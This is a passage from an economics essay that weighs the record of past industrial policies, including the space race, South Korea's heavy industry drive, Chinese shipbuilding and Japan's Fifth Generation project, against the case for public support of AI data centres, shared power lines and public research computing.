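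The space race has a weaker economic record. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at 4.4% of federal spending. Much of the money went to companies that already had useful technology, so it is hard to know whether NASA caused their growth. To address this problem in *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the counties and industries that already specialised in those technologies.

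In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the research, Kantor says companies in these industries grew by 35% to 50%. Other industries in the same counties did not gain, and neither did neighbouring counties. The contractors hired more people and produced more but did not become much more productive, even by 1992. Each dollar of spending raised output by about $0.30. Florida State University (2026) compares this with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general.

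That multiplier is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) put it at 1.6, more than five times the published figure. An even earlier draft, which Gross and Sampat cite, also reported faster productivity growth. The study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, so it would miss benefits from NASA's work with universities or in other industries.

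Kantor thinks the benefits did not spread because NASA mostly combined existing ideas and produced little new knowledge. Other public research seems to have done better. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies and estimated that non-defence research returned 140% to 210%. Their estimate is for research budgets in general, so it does not show that coordinating research towards one goal improves the return.

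### South Korea's heavy industry drive

From 1973 to 1979, South Korea's government promoted heavy and chemical industries. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) used the start and end of the policy to study its effects. The policy ended abruptly when the government cut back its support after the president was assassinated in 1979, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

*Manufacturing Revolutions* reports that the industries South Korea targeted grew significantly more than the others and kept their gains after the support ended. The industries that bought their products also gained, as big push theories predict. Murphy and colleagues had earlier suggested that a coordinated programme like South Korea's needs smaller subsidies than developing one industry at a time, because the industries support each other.

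But comparing industries within one country can exaggerate the national gain. If cheap loans to steelmakers left less credit for textile companies, steel would grow and textiles would shrink, and the gap between them would be larger than the benefit to the country. The government may also have picked industries that were about to grow anyway. Gains for the targeted industries' customers are better evidence of a national benefit than the growth of those industries alone.

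### Two programmes that disappointed

China's support for shipbuilding expanded the industry, which was probably what its government cared about most. The American Economic Association's *The returns to industrial policy* (2025) describes how, from 2006 to 2013, the state gave shipyards free coastal land and helped their customers finance ships, among other subsidies. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur studied the results in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, using firm-level data from 1998 to 2014. They found that investment, the number of shipyards and China's share of the world market all rose dramatically, but the return on the public money was low, many yards sat idle, and world ship prices fell.

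Most of the money went on helping new firms enter the industry, and Barwick and colleagues call this spending wasteful in *China's Industrial Policy*. They found subsidies for production and investment easier to justify, at least if the aim is market share. The government later concentrated support on a list of approved firms, but Barwick and colleagues (2019) found in *Industrial policy* that the list left out the most efficient firms. Because China published little about its subsidies, the researchers had to infer them from how firms behaved, so their results depend on their model of the industry.

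Japan's Fifth Generation project was much smaller. It cost ¥54 billion ($417 million) from 1982 to 1992, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). About 100 young engineers worked on computers that would solve problems using logic and many processors at once. The planners hoped these machines would suit the main computer applications of the 1990s, but the project produced no commercial success.

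Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that commercial success was never the goal of the FGCS project, and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world. The project did have some real achievements. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the speed it gained from parallel processing, and The New York Times reported that it had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. But almost any programme can look successful if its supporters choose the goal afterwards. A government that coordinates an industry around one design also risks that design becoming obsolete. The New York Times reported that Japan's analogue high-definition television was reaching the market after two decades of work, just as some engineers expected digital technology to replace it.

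### Famous programmes and missing comparisons

Researchers choose well-known programmes, and successful ones are more likely to be well known. If four of 20 programmes succeed, and researchers study all four successes but only one of the failures, 80% of the programmes in the literature will be successes, compared with 20% of all programmes. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions*, an article about the South Korean research, describes the evidence on industrial policy as mixed and piecemeal, and notes that similar policies in Latin America and Africa have a poor reputation. Spectacular failures attract attention too, so programmes with unremarkable results are probably the least likely to be studied.

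Few programmes have a natural comparison group. Kline and Moretti had one only because Congress failed to pass several bills, and Kantor and Whalley had to construct theirs using Soviet technology. The Fifth Generation project has no comparison group, because we can't observe how Japan would have done without it.

Even a good comparison usually measures output in the places or industries that received the money. A programme can raise output there without raising it nationally. Even if national output rises, people may be no better off, because the extra goods can cost more to produce than they are worth.

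| Programme | Supported places or industries | Whole country | Benefits compared with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Manufacturing grew | Small gain in productivity | Benefits 1.4 to 2.1 times costs |
| US wartime research | Patents and probably jobs grew | More patents in funded fields | Not estimated, but helped win the war |
| Space race | Contractors grew | Modest gain in output | Depends on the value of reaching the Moon |
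| South Korea's heavy industry | Targeted industries grew | Their customers also gained | Growth comparison can't settle it |
| Chinese shipbuilding | Investment and market share grew | Many shipyards sat idle | Low return |
| Fifth Generation project | No commercial success | Trained engineers | Unknown |

Any assessment of Chinese shipbuilding also depends on whose welfare counts. Low ship prices hurt shipyards in other countries but helped shipping companies everywhere. Similarly, part of the benefit of subsidised data centres could go to foreign customers through cheaper computing.

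### How AI data centres differ

AI data centres meet few of the conditions for a classic big push. Most of the spending goes on equipment that wears out too soon. The TVA's dams lasted for decades, but LBNL assumes that AI servers last five years. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networks make up $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT power. If the operator replaces this equipment every five years at the same cost, the site will cost $116 billion over 20 years, 90% of it for equipment. A government that pays a third of the initial cost, as the EU plans for its gigafactories, would cover only 11% of the 20-year total. Without further help, the site will stay in use only if its owner can afford to replace the chips.

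Most of the spending also leaves the country. In the shoe factory example, workers buy goods from other local factories. Domestic demand accounted for 53% of South Korea's industrial growth from 1955 to 1973, according to figures that Murphy and colleagues cite. American companies import most of what they buy for data centres, and a finished site employs few people. A data centre therefore creates little of the local demand that other industries need. The argument is stronger for Taiwan, which makes the chips, than for a country that installs them.

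South Korea's manufacturers gained when domestic suppliers of their materials expanded. AI users depend less on domestic supply because they can use data centres abroad. Domestic capacity helps them mainly if foreign capacity is scarce, if the law requires data to stay in the country, or if they fear that another government could cut them off.

Private companies are also investing without a government push. Congress gave the TVA about $20 billion between 1934 and 2000, measured in 2000 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly five times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In many places, each is large enough to pay for its own power line, just as the coffee industry was large enough to pay for Colombia's railways. Murphy and colleagues also point out that optimism can replace a government push, since companies that expect others to invest will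 invest themselves. AI companies have been very optimistic, though the fibre boom showed that optimism can also lead to too much capacity.

Few of the workers needed to build data centres are idle. Data centres already compete with other projects for electricians and equipment, so a programme that adds to demand now would partly displace other construction. Barwick and colleagues found that China would have wasted less if it had supported shipyards in slumps instead of booms. A government that waited for a slump in AI investment might get cheaper chips and take fewer builders from other work, but it would have less computing power in the meantime.

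### Where coordination could still pay

The big push argument fits AI best in the case of shared power lines. A large transmission line can take more than ten years to plan and build, while a data centre takes about two. Grid companies don't want to build until customers commit, and customers hold back because the site may not have power. Murphy and colleagues list power stations among the projects that may need public support if they must be built before demand arrives.

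A government or grid operator can break this deadlock by planning for many users at once, as ERCOT's Batch Zero partly does in Texas. Deposits and minimum payments make the users commit, which reduces the risk of building expensive power lines that go largely unused. If demand for AI falls, a factory or a city can use the power, whereas five-year-old AI chips have little value outside AI.

Shared sites have similar advantages, because several smaller companies could use one substation and one set of permits when none of them could afford a site alone. Sharing helps the largest cloud companies less, because they can fill a site themselves. A programme that prepares sites should therefore check whether companies of the intended size want them.

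The case for joint purchasing is weaker. Universities or governments that order chips together might get a lower price or earlier delivery. But while chips are scarce, the order would mostly take them from other buyers, unless it led a supplier to expand production. A long-term purchase guarantee could do that by reducing the supplier's risk. The largest technology companies have already committed so much money that a government's order wouldn't make much difference unless it were very large or covered something those companies don't buy.

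Public computing for research has a different justification, because a university may be unable to outbid a company for chips even when its research would benefit many people who never pay for it. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate high returns to non-defence research, which makes this justification plausible, but their estimates are for research as a whole, and extra computing could be worth much more or much less than extra scientists. Whalley, writing about the space race, advises judging a programme with a specific mission mainly by how much people value completing the mission. For public computing, that might mean counting the research that would have been impossible without it, or the government services that no longer depend on a foreign supplier.

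Public AI computing programmes are too new to have a long-run record, but the EU could prepare a good test of their effects. Far more sites have expressed interest in hosting gigafactories than the EU plans to support, and the unsuccessful ones could serve as a comparison group, like the regional authorities that Congress never approved. Researchers could follow both groups for ten years and compare how much computing power they install, how many companies move in, and whether the supported sites replace their first chips without another subsidy. With at most five winners, the results would be imprecise. They would also be biased if the EU chooses the most promising sites, as it presumably will. If the EU published all applicants' scores, researchers could reduce this bias by comparing the winners with the sites that narrowly missed out.
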